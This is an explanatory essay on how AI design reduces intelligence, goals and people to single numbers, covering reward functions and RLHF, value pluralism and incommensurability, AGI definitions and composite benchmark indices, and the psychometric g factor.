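# Reductive measures of intelligence and value pluralism in AI system design

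## What are reductive measures, and what is value pluralism?

A reductive measure, such as a school grade or gross domestic product, is a single number or a small set of categories that stands for something with many parts. Builders of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on such measures at nearly every stage. They rank systems by test scores, train them to raise a numerical reward, and adjust their behaviour to fit people's pooled preferences. Critics in design, social theory and philosophy object that these measures leave out much of what different people and cultures value. Many appeal to value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values which do not all reduce to one.

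Suppose a public library installs an AI assistant to recommend books and answer readers' questions, and the managers judge it by the number of loans per week. The staff want loans too, but they also care about the range of books people read and about readers of minority languages, who may have only a few shelves to choose from. If the assistant recommends the same dozen thrillers to everyone, loans can rise while the range narrows and readers of Somali or Tigrinya stop coming.

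The example involves three reductions. When the library picked a supplier, it probably checked the underlying model's rank on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. This reduces intelligence to a score. Judging the assistant by loans reduces the goal of serving the town's readers to an objective that a computer can count. And if the assistant learns its recommendations from everybody's pooled ratings, or sorts borrowers into "English" and "other", it reduces people to an average or a category. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) say that AI systems average by default because they learn from statistics.

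These reductions can fail in different ways. A benchmark score may be poor evidence of how the model will handle a question in Tigrinya. The loan count may be accurate and still make a bad target. An average can be an accurate and harmless description of the whole town but describe hardly anyone who lives there.

### How designers give a system its aims

Loans per week is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the managers use in place of what they care about. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with what they care about. Optimisation is the search for whatever makes a chosen quantity as large as possible. A manager who checks the loan figures once a year is measuring but hardly optimising, whereas software that tries thousands of recommendations and keeps those that produce the most loans is optimising hard.

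A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, and training adjusts a learning system to make that number large. The library's engineers could write a one-line rule that gives one point for every loan that follows a recommendation. The system tries different recommendations, and training makes the kinds that earned more points more likely. This process doesn't require any notion of what a library is for. Anything the engineers left out of the rule earns points only when it happens to go along with loans.

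Many aims are hard to express as a rule of this kind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives the example of helpfulness, which is difficult to specify formally but people can rate when they see it. Preference training starts from such judgements. The model writes two answers to the same question, a person picks the better one, and the developers collect many of these choices. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward for the first model. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists variants: direct preference optimisation learns directly from the comparisons, and Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate the feedback.

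A choice between two answers reveals little about what someone values. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that a person may pick an answer out of deep ethical commitment, on a whim, to conform, or because they misunderstood the options, and that the data look identical in every case. Developers usually then combine the choices of many people. According to *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), they currently optimise general-purpose systems for a single objective, "averaged human preferences".

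Alignment means making an AI system act according to intended goals or human values. The two can differ widely. An assistant that does nothing but raise loans is well aligned with the managers' objective but perhaps badly aligned with what the staff value. Value specification is the task of stating or teaching what an AI system should aim at and respect. This can be done through a reward function, a list of principles, a reward model, or an estimate of people's goals that the system infers from their behaviour.

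Researchers often don't define what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a proxy for them, and 90% treated them as measurable. The sampling favours that result, because the review began with four much-cited papers, three of them about training on human preferences or feedback, and added later work that cites those four. This method will pick up few people who come to alignment from ethics or law. The figures are probably a fair description, though, of the research tradition behind today's assistants.

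### Value pluralism and its neighbours

People speak of happiness, liberty, friendship and justice as though they were different values. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), Elinor Mason asks whether they really are, or whether they all reduce to one "supervalue". Value monists hold that there is only one basic value. A hedonist, for instance, thinks only pleasure is good in itself, and that friendship and knowledge are good because they bring it about. Pluralists hold that there are several basic values. Almost everyone accepts that many different things *have* value, so the disagreement is about what makes them valuable.

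Monists can also criticize a measure as incomplete. A librarian who believes that only readers' well-being matters, for example, can still complain that the number of loans is a poor measure of well-being. Pluralists add that even a perfect measure of one basic value would leave the others unmeasured.

The best-known pluralist is Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford historian of ideas. In *On the Pursuit of the Ideal*, an address that The New York Review of Books printed in March 1988, Berlin described the shock of reading Machiavelli, who set the pagan virtues that built Rome beside Christian humility and offered no higher standard for choosing between them. This shook an assumption that Berlin found almost everywhere in Western thought, that every genuine question has one true answer and that these answers all fit together. One of his examples is the clash between justice and mercy. A judge can impose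 the full sentence that a crime deserves, which is just, or forgive, which is merciful, but cannot do both. The conflict does not come from a misunderstanding, and more information would not remove it. On Berlin's view, either decision may mean losing something of real worth for good.

Pluralists take regret as evidence for their view. It seems reasonable to regret an option one rightly turned down, but this would be odd if all value were of one kind and the better option simply contained more of it. Mason reports a monist reply from Thomas Hurka, who says that someone who can give either five units of pleasure to one person or ten to another should give the ten, and may still be sorry that the first person gets nothing. Mason thinks that this explains the regret but not the sense of a *moral* loss, because for a monist of this type only the quantity of pleasure counts morally. Monists can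 also argue that their theory is simpler and that it explains why the items on a pluralist's list belong there. Patricia Marino answers that an explanation with fewer principles is no better if there really are several. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, so it would be unwise to rest a case about AI design on pluralism being true.

The preference-satisfaction theory of value comes close to what AI developers do in practice. It holds that things are valuable because people desire them, so there is a single source of value but many valuable things. The problem, as Mason explains, is that people desire things that are bad for them, or desire things by mistake. A theorist can count only informed desires, but then something other than desire seems to determine what is valuable, and the theory may be pluralist after all. Developers make a similar but more modest restriction when they discard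 careless ratings or ask raters to choose carefully.

Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism, roughly the view that no moral view is more correct than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines relativism more exactly as the view that the truth or justification of moral judgements is not universal but relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Berlin likened relativism to a difference in taste between coffee and champagne, about which there is no more to say, whereas pluralists think moral differences can be discussed further. In *Moral pluralism*, Weinstock (1998) distinguishes pluralists from relativists by their acceptance of rational constraints on what can count as a moral value. Berlin would allow no compromise over slavery or ritual murder. A pluralist librarian can value both wide reading and high circulation and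 still call it plainly wrong to turn readers away because of the language they speak.

It is less clear whether Berlin was justified in taking this position. Joshua Cherniss and Henry Hardy note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin that he called values both human creations and objective, and they concede that the charge of relativism is hard to dismiss entirely. Some writing on AI also conflates pluralism with relativism. Smart and colleagues, for example, describe pluralism as recognising that values are "culturally relative", which a pluralist need not accept.

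Political pluralism, the view that different groups in a society should share power, does not require value pluralism. A library board that reserves seats for each language community practises political pluralism, even if all its members are hedonists, who believe that only pleasure is valuable in itself. Value pluralism can help justify such a board, but so can fairness or doubt about who is right.

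The word "monism" causes a similar confusion. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses it for the assumption that a single reward model can capture one universal set of human preferences. That assumption is about whether people agree, which has little to do with how many basic values there are. People might all agree that justice and mercy are separate values, while hedonists, who think pleasure is the only basic value, might disagree about which books give pleasure. Pluralistic alignment aims to design AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set. Much of this work responds to ordinary disagreement between people and would be worth doing whichever theory of value is true.

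### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that it is easy to infer the second from the first. If pleasure and fairness share no unit, nobody can say how much more one is worth than the other, but it may still be possible to rank two options. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes an example from Chang: a state policy of proportional punishment does more for the state's political legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket, even supposing that justice and mercy share no unit. The comparison has to specify legitimacy because, on Chang's account, one thing is only ever better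 than another in some respect.

The standard example of options that really might be incomparable is Joseph Raz's choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Neither career seems better. They do not seem equal either, because if they were, a slightly improved legal career, such as one with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be. Some philosophers reply that one career is better but we cannot tell which, and others that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Chang suggests that the two may be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal, and keeps "incomparable" for options that stand in none of these relations. Usage is inconsistent, and the encyclopedia's current entry applies "incommensurable" to the careers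 themselves.

The library's staff mostly face the easier case, in which they can rank options without a common unit. They have no exchange rate between loans and Somali readers, but they can still judge that it is better to give up a handful of loans to open a Somali collection. The lack of a common unit therefore doesn't by itself show that no ranking is possible. Whether one reward function can represent such rankings is a separate, mathematical question.

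### Why people simplify

Prominent sceptics about a single scale of value have accepted that people need to simplify. Aristotle denied that money could measure everything valuable, but Chang notes that he hinted a stipulated unit of currency might be good enough for "practical purposes". Berlin thought trade-offs were unavoidable and suspected that utilitarian solutions, though sometimes wrong, were "more often beneficent".

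Loans per week is very easy to collect, it means the same thing in every branch, and a town council can check it. By contrast, a manager with twelve aims and no weights between them can justify nearly any decision after the fact. Using one number also doesn't commit anyone to monism. Philosophers distinguish what makes an action right from how a person should decide what to do, and someone who believes in many values can sensibly follow a simple rule if it tends to serve all of them.

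Spizzirri, who draws on Berlin to argue that no fixed specification is enough for robust alignment, makes a similar concession. Spizzirri writes that fixed specifications are often adequate for tools that are bounded, task-specific and monitored from outside, and that the danger grows with autonomous systems that change the world the specifications were written for. The library assistant is close to a tool of this kind, but what it recommends this year shapes what people will ask for next year.

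When critics discuss whether a simplified measure does harm, they tend to treat three claims as one, namely that the measure is incomplete, that optimising it does harm, and that a better design exists. The first is the easiest to establish, since two weeks with the same number of loans but very different ranges of books would be enough. The second is a claim about causes, so it requires a comparison, perhaps between branches where the assistant trains on loans and similar branches where it does not. A list of omitted values is not enough, because an omitted value may hold steady or even rise along with the loans. The third needs its own evidence, because the loan count could be doing real damage and still be the best measure anyone has so far managed to run. Showing that a better design exists requires building one and trying it under the same conditions, at a price the library can pay.

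## How is the intelligence of a machine turned into one number?

The library in the earlier example probably chose its supplier by a model's rank on a benchmark. To produce that rank, someone has to pick the tasks, decide how much each one counts, and choose how to combine the results. These decisions can change which model ranks first, even under the most abstract definition of machine intelligence.

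### A definition in one formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two computer scientists, wanted a definition that made no reference to human beings. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

The agent, π, is any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything computable that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Σ sums over all such environments, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

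The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), weights each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Simpler environments therefore count more, reflecting Occam's razor. No program can compute K for every environment, so Υ is a definition of intelligence that no one could run as a test.

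The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter's formula requires a reference machine, a particular universal computer on which to measure lengths. Switching machines changes any length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. But this formula uses the length in an exponent, so a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

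Suppose the only environments were a maze and a card game. One agent expects a reward of 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and a second agent expects the reverse. On a machine where the maze takes a ten-bit program and the card game a twelve-bit one, the maze counts four times as much, so the first agent scores 3.8/4,096 and the second 1.7/4,096. On a machine with card-dealing among its basic instructions, the program lengths might be reversed, and the second agent would win by the same margin.

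Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any computable policy, even one that always presses the same button, some reference machine gives a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the top score on a given machine, can score near the minimum on another. Both results use a reference machine that assigns a very short program to an environment where rewards stop permanently once the agent departs from a chosen policy. The score then depends almost entirely on following that policy.

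Using a natural machine instead of such contrived ones seems to avoid the most extreme weights, but there is no agreed formal definition of "natural", so somebody still has to choose. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI with the breadth of human abilities. Majumdar defines generality as average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, within a stated budget of computing and time, and proves that every version of this definition depends on the distribution. A system that barely qualifies as AGI can stop qualifying if slightly more weight goes to tasks it fails.

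### Ten abilities and their average

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a less abstract list of tasks, drawn from human psychology. It sets the standard for AGI at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten categories come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities based on more than a century of statistical work on test scores. Each category is worth ten points, and the total is the AGI score. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

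| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Several generations of models have followed GPT-5, so its column is now a historical record. The method matters more here than the total.

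Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to favour breadth. Equal weights can still give some abilities more influence than others, depending on how the mind is divided into domains. Memory takes up three of the ten domains and mathematics only one. Merging the three memory domains and weighting the resulting eight equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 65.

The items within a domain also reflect choices. The reading and writing domain includes English punctuation and spelling, and the sample questions on general knowledge cover the Congress of Vienna, the American civil rights movement and the name of the US president. Other questions cover world history and Iran's Guardian Council, but a well-educated adult in Addis Ababa would probably have written a different list.

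GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories and still got more than half marks overall. This is possible because an ordinary average lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another, a property called compensability. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that a system with a serious gap in an essential ability isn't general, however good its other abilities are.

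The choice of mean can change which of two assistants for the library ranks higher. Assistant A scores 90 on readers' questions in English and 20 on questions in Tigrinya, and assistant B scores 50 on both. The arithmetic mean adds an assistant's two scores and halves the sum. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root, and the harmonic mean divides two by the sum of their reciprocals.

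| | English | Tigrinya | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 42 | 33 | 20 |
| Assistant B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A wins on the arithmetic mean and loses on all the others. An extra point counts the same in either language under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean an extra point in Tigrinya counts four and a half times as much for A as one in English. If a librarian who speaks Tigrinya sits at the next desk, A's strength makes up for its weakness, and the arithmetic mean is reasonable. If the assistant is the only help at the desk, good English answers should not cancel out bad Tigrinya ones. The choice of mean therefore depends on how the abilities combine in use, which cannot be determined from the scores alone.

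These means all come from one formula, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches negative infinity. Fourati applied the formula to the ten domains. GPT-5 gets 58 with the arithmetic mean (one point more than the table above adds up to), 16 with the geometric mean, and 0 with the harmonic mean.

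GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on the floor of one millionth that Fourati substitutes for zeros. Without a floor, the mean would be 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. With a floor of one thousandth, the domain scores in the table would give about 31. The stricter means are also very sensitive to the weakest domain. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30 per cent, a change that Fourati simulates, adds three points to the arithmetic mean but lifts the geometric mean into the fifties.

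As a compromise, Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a 7 and GPT-5 a 24. Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning test on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak evidence for the compromise, since percentages on different tests have no common scale. The objection to letting an average hide a zero is much stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

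### A composite ranking

Buyers and journalists are more likely to see a composite index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes a well-known index called the Intelligence Index. Version 5 is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the score.

| Category | Test | Weight | Task |
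|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects with thousands of source files |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office workflows across several simulated apps |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions on long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Computing tasks carried out by typed commands |
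| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research workflows |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions: 10% for accuracy, 5% for not guessing |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Difficult questions of reasoning and knowledge |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index in November 2026 with a score of 65 (O’Shei, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62, five points above its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon followed with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

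Scores from such different tests have to be converted before they can be combined. AA-Briefcase, for instance, produces an Elo rating, the kind of score chess players earn from wins and losses. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a figure between 0 and 1. Other AI models judge the pairs of submissions behind the rating, partly on which has the deeper analysis and which looks more professional.

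The index lets a high score on one test make up for a low score on another. Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6.2 Astra does not know the answer to a factual question, it guesses 59 per cent of the time. Avoiding such guesses counts for 5 per cent of the index, so eliminating them would add about three points. An improvement of twenty percentage points on FrontierCode would add just as much. A library that answers the public's questions would hardly value the two improvements equally. Within some tests, however, Artificial Analysis does not let strengths offset failures. A coding attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, and so does an office task if the model breaks a rule it was supposed to follow.

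The index consists mainly of English text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately and doesn't count those results in the score. Its multilingual index covers sixteen languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, but not Somali or Tigrinya. The score also leaves out time and cost. O'Shei notes that Fable 5.2, which scored 65, took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. Gemini 4 Neon came within four points of that score, taking about 21 minutes and costing $6.44 per task, according to Artificial Analysis.

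Revisions to the index show how much the selection of tests matters. On September 3, 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored that model level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. The next day, after changes to sampling and grading, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra four points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, which upgraded one test and added another, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53. In version 5, introduced in late October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Astra was second with 57 and Fable 5.1 was outside the top three. The same revision widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that developers publish for others to download) from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was not yet available to download. The best open-weight models that were available trailed the leader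 by 26 points.

It makes sense to change the tests, because a test no longer separates models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly, and because public questions can leak into training data. In version 5, private test sets or held-out answers account for 60 per cent of the index. The physics test leaves out 30 questions that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. But Raschka (2026) points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that, because the tests change, a difference between scores from two versions may reflect the tests as well as the models.

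A different index can also rank a different model first. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra scored 166 on the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 scored three points higher in software engineering.

### Learning efficiency and economic value

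All of these scores measure what a system can already do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, or how well a system learns new tasks given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. A chess program trained on millions of games may beat a child who learned the rules last month and still be less intelligent in this sense. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, similarly argue that a benchmark score mixes a model's capacity with its exposure to the material, so a low score may only mean that the material was missing from its training data.

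The ARC-AGI tests, which Chollet began, are meant to avoid this by using puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the best competition entry scored 24 per cent in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, all of which people can solve, where the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

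ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. With the other, its earlier reasoning stayed available between moves, and the harness condensed long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar increase for GPT-5.6 Sol.

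Which score measures the model's intelligence depends on whether its working memory counts as part of the system or as outside help. The standard harness treats all models alike, which makes them easier to compare. But the higher score seems a better guide to what Astra can do, because human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Astra also learned quickly, and ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. However, counting actions leaves out the training Astra had before the game, which Chollet's definition of intelligence takes into account.

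Economic definitions leave out how a skill arose. OpenAI's charter, which Subasioglu and Subasioglu quote, describes AGI as able to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They also cite a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. By that standard, a system could come to count as generally intelligent because its owner raised the price. The charter's definition is more sensible, but it still counts care work only when someone is paid for it, which excludes a daughter who looks after her father at home.

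Even a benchmark limited to paid work requires someone to choose which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately leave out government and real estate because they expect the most advanced models to matter most in other fields. This selection suits an investor tracking the most advanced models much better than it suits a public library.

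A high rank also doesn't mean that a model is good enough for a given job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its Capabilities Index.

### Value judgements in the definitions

Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that definitions of AGI contain political, social and ethical assumptions, often presented as engineering matters. For example, defining AGI by economic output involves a judgement about which work matters, and comparing a machine with "a human" involves choosing which human. They want the people affected by these systems to have a say in such choices.

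Subasioglu and Subasioglu call definitions of intelligence "thick evaluative concepts". A thick concept both describes and judges. When we call someone brave, for example, we say that they faced danger and praise them for it. Likewise, when we call a system intelligent, we say that it can do certain things and that they are worth doing well.

As a result, the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, psychological domains and learning efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic one without evidence on how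 far AI replaces workers. The evidence it used dated from 2024 and 2025, and a single author did the scoring. The latest ARC-AGI results would make the verdict on learning efficiency much harder to defend today, but the definitions would still disagree.

Value judgements enter an intelligence score when somebody selects and weights the tasks, but that doesn't make the score arbitrary. The model's results on those tasks are as objective as the grading. Similarly, a statistics office that measures inflation has to decide which goods go into the basket, and different baskets give different rates, but once the basket is fixed the rate is a matter of fact.

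### The case for one number

Artificial Analysis concedes that its index has limitations and may not suit every use, but considers it more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. The October results give some support to using a composite. No model led on all nine tests, and by Artificial Analysis' figures, six models from five companies each came first on at least one. Without a composite, each of those companies could have advertised its model as the best in the world by citing a test it led. Weights that an outsider fixes in advance make it harder for a company to choose the test that favors it.

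A fixed number also helps people follow change. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines meet them, and a published threshold at least lets everyone see when someone moves it. Governments and contracts may need such a threshold. Aguilera Briones compares an AGI definition from a company that profits from it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, and thinks any public standard should state who wrote it, who checks it and who may revise it.

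Some comparisons between models hold whatever weights are chosen. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, so no set of weights, and none of Fourati's means, can put GPT-4 ahead. The claim that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4 is therefore much better supported than the claim that it is 57 per cent of the way to general intelligence. Comparisons between the current leading models depend more on the weights, because each model is better than the others at something.

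This is a reason to publish the component scores along with the total. Fourati could recalculate the AGI score only because the ten domain scores were public. The library could recalculate an index in the same way, giving half the weight to a test in the languages its readers speak, if such a test exists.

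## Is there a single capacity behind the scores?

An average of ten test scores would be easier to defend if all ten tests measured the same thing, as ten thermometers in one room do. The tests behind an AI ranking look very different, but they could still depend on a common ability. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether human test scores reflect such an ability, and researchers now apply the same statistics to AI models.

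### Spearman's inference

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results and noticed that pupils who did well in one subject usually did well in others. *High-performing teams* gives the example of a pupil with high marks in botany, who was likely to have high marks in mathematics and music too.

A correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they show no such tendency, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Mental tests nearly always correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation in people is about 0.45 to 0.50 across a wide range of tests.

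Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, now written *g*, which he pictured as a "general mental energy" that people draw on in every subject. Strictly, *g* is only the statistical dimension that captures most of what scores on different mental tests have in common. Researchers can calculate it from test scores alone, but the claim that a mental energy produces it is a hypothesis about the mind.

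The simplest way to look for a single dimension behind the scores is principal component analysis. The analyst first rescales the tests so that each has an average of 0 and the same spread. Each person is then a point in a space with one axis per test. Positive correlations between tests stretch the cloud of points into roughly the shape of a cigar, and the first principal component runs along its length. A person's position along this component is a weighted sum of their scores, with the weights chosen to spread people out as far as possible.

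The component's share of the variance is the proportion of all the differences in scores that lies along this direction. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.47, their first principal component accounts for 52 per cent of the variance. The average correlation largely determines that share. Any set of positively correlated tests will have a first component of this kind, whatever produced the correlations.

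Many psychologists prefer factor analysis, a related method that separates the variance a test shares with the other tests from the variance specific to it. It therefore usually attributes a somewhat smaller share of the total variance to a general factor. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor.

### Cause or summary?

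Researchers can treat a factor as the cause of test performance or as its consequence. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most statistical models of *g* treat it as a cause. A price index, by contrast, is a consequence. It summarises the prices of bread, rent and fuel, but a rise in the index does not make them more expensive.

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the positive manifold does not require a common cause of Spearman's kind. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 abilities, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, which is close to what psychologists find in real people. Yet no ability influences any other, and hardly any is used in every test.

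Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, the mutualism model, in which abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows a maths lesson more easily, and practice with maths problems may improve the child's reading. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ability's final level equals its own starting potential plus a quarter of the other's final level. If the starting potentials are unrelated, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25²), or 0.47. The model therefore produces a general factor in adults even though they had no general ability as children.

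There is good evidence that *g* is more than a product of one particular set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which general factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95. Even *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, a paper about what other factors add, calls *g* one of the best predictors of performance at school and work. In a widely used adult intelligence test, the parts with the highest loadings on *g* also best predicted school grades.

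These findings don't show which of the three explanations is right. A sum of hundreds of small abilities would also be stable from one large set of tests to the next, and it would predict school grades because schoolwork uses many of the same abilities. The explanations differ more in what they imply about training. If a child practises one skill and improves, mutualism predicts that other abilities will gradually benefit. Thomson's theory predicts gains only on tests that use the practised abilities, and Spearman's account gives no reason to expect practice at one skill to raise the general energy. *g* is among the best-established results in psychology as a summary of how people's scores vary, but researchers still dispute whether anything in the mind corresponds to it.

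### Evidence from outside the West

Much of the evidence for *g* came from Western countries, so *g* could have been a product of Western schooling. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) collected existing data on 52,340 people from 97 samples in non-industrialised countries. Factor analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples and several factors in the other 26. The researchers then analysed those factors to see whether they shared a common factor, and in 23 samples they did. The remaining three samples were ambiguous because two did not allow the second analysis and one gave different results depending on the method.

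How many factors researchers keep can make *g* easier or harder to find. Warne and Burningham registered their methods before they saw the data, which removes the suspicion that they chose methods to get the answer they wanted. The 71 samples are still stronger evidence than the 23, because when a first analysis finds only two or three factors and they correlate positively, a second analysis can hardly find more than one.

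The first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, much as in Western samples, leaving more than half unexplained. On a test scaled like an IQ test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from *g* alone would typically miss a person's score by about 11 points.

The choice of tests also affects the strength of the factor. Warne points out in notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019) that the strongest first factor, with 86.3 per cent of the variance, came from a study with four tests, three of them written tests of verbal ability. More varied sets of tests have also produced the positive manifold. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 pairs correlated positively.

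The best-known evidence against a single capacity comes from a study in Kenya. Sternberg (2001), in *The relationship between academic and practical intelligence*, tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a rural village on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which the villagers consider important for coping with their environment. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on some school-type tests.

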